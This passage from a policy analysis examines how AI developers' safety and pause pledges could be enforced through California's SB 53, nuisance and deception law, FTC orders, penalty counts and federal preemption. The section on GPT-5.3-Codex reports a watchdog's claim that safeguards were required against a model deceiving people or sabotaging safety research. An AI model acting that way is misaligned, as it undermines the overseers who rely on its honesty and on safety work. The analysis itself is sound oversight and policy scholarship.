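Courts may also dismiss vague pledges as aspirations. In *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017), investors sued after the chief executive broke the ethics code the company had promoted. A federal appeals court ruled against them, partly because such codes are "inherently aspirational". The case concerned securities fraud, which has a different legal test, but a company would surely cite it if sued over a promise to "strongly consider" pausing. A pledge with a number, a method of measurement and a stated consequence would be easier to enforce.

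California's nuisance claim doesn't require a promise, so if it succeeds, a judge could restrict dangerous testing even by a company that had never published a safety policy. State courts have disagreed about how far nuisance law extends. A California appeals court in 2017 largely upheld an order making three companies pay to clean up lead paint, while Oklahoma's supreme court in 2021 rejected a nuisance claim over opioids. Automated research would be a difficult case because the state would have to show a threat to the public, and any threat from faster research may not be visible to a court until late.

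### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The closest thing to a public test of SB 53's adherence duty began in February 2026. Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex.

OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that the framework therefore required extra safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself, such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released it without them.

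OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model was rated High in cybersecurity and could also work independently for long periods, which it did not believe this model could do. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it was confident it had complied with SB 53. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who later criticised Anthropic's draft bill, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

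This resembles the hardest of the three cases under the state laws, in which a company keeps its promise on paper but interprets it in its own favour. Since the adherence duty has no good-faith exception, the state could have asked a judge what the framework meant. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public action seems to have followed. OpenAI's interpretation may have been right, but if it was wrong, the company benefited from it anyway.

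A lack of specialists may also have held California back. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that Bonta's office announced plans in November 2025 to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". California also has a financial reason for caution. The Los Angeles Times reports that AI companies attracted $366 billion of venture capital to the state in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued anyway, which is some evidence that the money is not always decisive. But he sued after a spectacular attack, and a dispute over a threshold is unlikely to create as much public pressure.

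### The Federal Trade Commission

Federal deception law is another way to enforce a pledge. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a business whose statement or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It has used this power for more than twenty years to hold companies to privacy policies that no law required them to write.

In one of those cases, Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme, promised not to rent out customers' personal information without their consent. It later changed that promise and, according to the FTC, rented out information it had collected under the old policy. The company settled in 2004 and agreed to get customers' consent before applying such changes to data it had already collected.

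Like Gateway, a developer that weakens a pause pledge has already benefited from its old promise, in this case by gaining customers and recruits. But Gateway's customers could point to specific information that the company had collected under specific terms. Someone who bought a chatbot subscription last year would struggle to show that they bought it because of a pledge about research speed. A business that signed a long contract after asking about safety might have a better argument.

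The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It can obtain an order, often lasting twenty years, and seek fines if the company breaks it. Facebook settled an FTC privacy case in 2012, and in 2019 agreed to pay $5 billion over allegations that it had broken the resulting order. A settlement could make a pause pledge enforceable in the same way. If a developer accepted an order with a clear trigger for pausing, it could no longer change that trigger by itself.

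Reuters's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that an official confirmed an industry-wide investigation on 30 September. The FTC has not accused any company of breaking a pause pledge. Its leaders are presidential appointees, so under President Trump they may not be eager to punish a company for failing to slow down.

### What the penalties amount to

OpenAI's revenue was reportedly running at more than $40 billion a year in August 2026. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million, the maximum penalty under SB 53, in roughly 13 minutes.

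The total depends far more on how a court counts violations than on the amount for each one. The table uses four invented counts.

| What a court might penalise | Total | Time OpenAI takes to receive it |
|---|---|---|
| One breach of SB 53 at $1 million | $1 million | 13 minutes |
| 80 violations by each of two defendants at $2,500 | $400,000 | 5 minutes |
| A breach of SB 53 on each of 90 days at $1 million | $90 million | 20 hours |
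| One million misled users at $2,500 each | $2.5 billion | 23 days |

The third row is uncertain because SB 53 does not specify whether each day counts separately. The fourth has some precedent. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The courts treated each deceptive communication as a separate violation, which led to hundreds of thousands of violations at $1,250 each. A state could try to count a pause pledge in a similar way, though it would have to show that people were likely to see the pledge and be misled.

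Even 90 daily fines of $1 million each would not deter the hypothetical company in the escrow example, which gained $3 billion by continuing and had a 30% chance of losing its deposit. If it had the same chance of having to pay the fines, they would cost it an average of $27 million, less than 1% of the gain. A court would have to find more than 10,000 violations to deter the company.

An injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something) would matter more. The extra civil penalty for disobeying one under the Unfair Competition Law is only up to $6,000 a day, but a judge can also hold people in contempt and jail them. Managers who are willing to pay fines with the company's money may be less willing to risk jail. The Florida Attorney General's Office is trying another way to reach an individual, by seeking to hold Sam Altman personally liable in its suit over alleged harm from ChatGPT.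 That suit also relies on deception and nuisance law.

If California and OpenAI settled, they could write monitoring duties, and perhaps a trigger for pausing, into a court judgment. OpenAI would then need the court's approval to weaken those terms. Nothing suggests the state is asking for such a trigger. Its complaint mentions recursive self-improvement only as one reason oversight is becoming more important.

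Damage to its reputation could cost a company more than any fine in the table. If a court finding of deception cut the value of a $1 trillion company by 1%, its owners would lose $10 billion. A loss that large would be a much better deterrent than the fines, but its size is a guess. Investors might ignore a broken pause pledge, or even welcome it, if they expected faster research to make the company more valuable.

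### The threat of preemption

Federal law can preempt, or displace, state law on the same subject, which could stop states from enforcing their AI laws. In July 2025, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, so supporters of preemption looked for other ways to get it.

President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025, three weeks before SB 53 took effect. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered onerous. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband funding. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act remain valid unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them, perhaps by giving a federal agency the power to do so.

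Companies can also challenge state laws themselves. Elon Musk's xAI sued California in December 2025 over AB 2013, arguing that describing its training data would reveal trade secrets and that the state would in effect be taking its property without compensation. A federal judge refused to block the law while the case continues, and xAI has appealed, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*. AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* dates the refusal to 4 March 2026. The judge has not yet finally decided whether the law is valid, so the wiki slightly overstates the decision when it describes it as the first federal ruling upholding a state AI transparency law. xAI also sued Colorado in April over its AI Act.

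Neither case concerns SB 53, but IAPP warns that the California appeal could weaken transparency laws across the country. SB 53 has a better defence against the trade secret argument because it lets developers redact their secrets. If a court still ruled that California could not make a company publish its framework, the duty to follow it would lose much of its practical value, because the company could stop publishing and outsiders would have no text to compare with its conduct.

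The proposals in Congress differ in how much state law they would leave in place. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the original FRONTIER Act would override state audit rules, while Trahan's rewrite would preempt only less stringent state laws and let states go further.

It can be hard to tell which of two laws is less stringent. Suppose the federal law requires a yearly outside audit but lets companies amend their frameworks freely, while a state law requires no audit but makes companies wait six months before weakening a trigger. The federal law does more to uncover breaches, but the state law does more to stop a company from avoiding a breach by weakening the trigger first. Judges who compared the laws as a whole might strike down the waiting period, even though it would protect a pause pledge more than the audit would. The waiting period would survive a provision-by-provision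 comparison. A careful drafter would specify in the federal law which comparison applies.

The FRONTIER Act's daily penalties would be much heavier than SB 53's. But if Congress replaced the state duty with the federal one and let only federal officials enforce it, an administration that disliked pauses could decline to impose those penalties, and California could not enforce the duty itself.

It isn't yet clear how much state law Anthropic's draft bill would leave standing, since the company has promised to revise that part.

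If Congress overrode only state laws written specifically for AI, California's older Unfair Competition Law would probably survive, because it applies to every business. California could then still sue over a deceptive pledge after losing SB 53. A broader federal clause, covering any state requirement about catastrophic AI risk, might block that suit too.

### The new Congress

Broad preemption became less likely in November, when Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. But Trahan's rewrite would still need Republican votes, because Senate rules generally require 60 votes to end debate and a united Democratic party would be four short. If Trump vetoed the bill and every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so a united Democratic party would need as many as 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Supporters of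 preemption likewise cannot pass their version without many Democrats. For now, the most likely result may be that Congress leaves the state laws in place and passes nothing stronger.

Democrats in Congress can investigate without the president's signature. Lau and colleagues report that the Democrats' oversight plans include how AI companies disclose safety incidents. A congressional committee could subpoena a developer to find out how much of its research its models now do, and publish the answer. The committee could not order a pause, but it might obtain figures that a state attorney general could use.

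In the same elections, Democrats gained full control of six more states and won the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Both parties have shown interest in these cases, since Florida's attorney general is a Republican and the eight states that sued OpenAI in October were a bipartisan group. Every state has a law against deceptive business practices, so any of these attorneys general could bring a case over a broken pause pledge without waiting for a new AI law.
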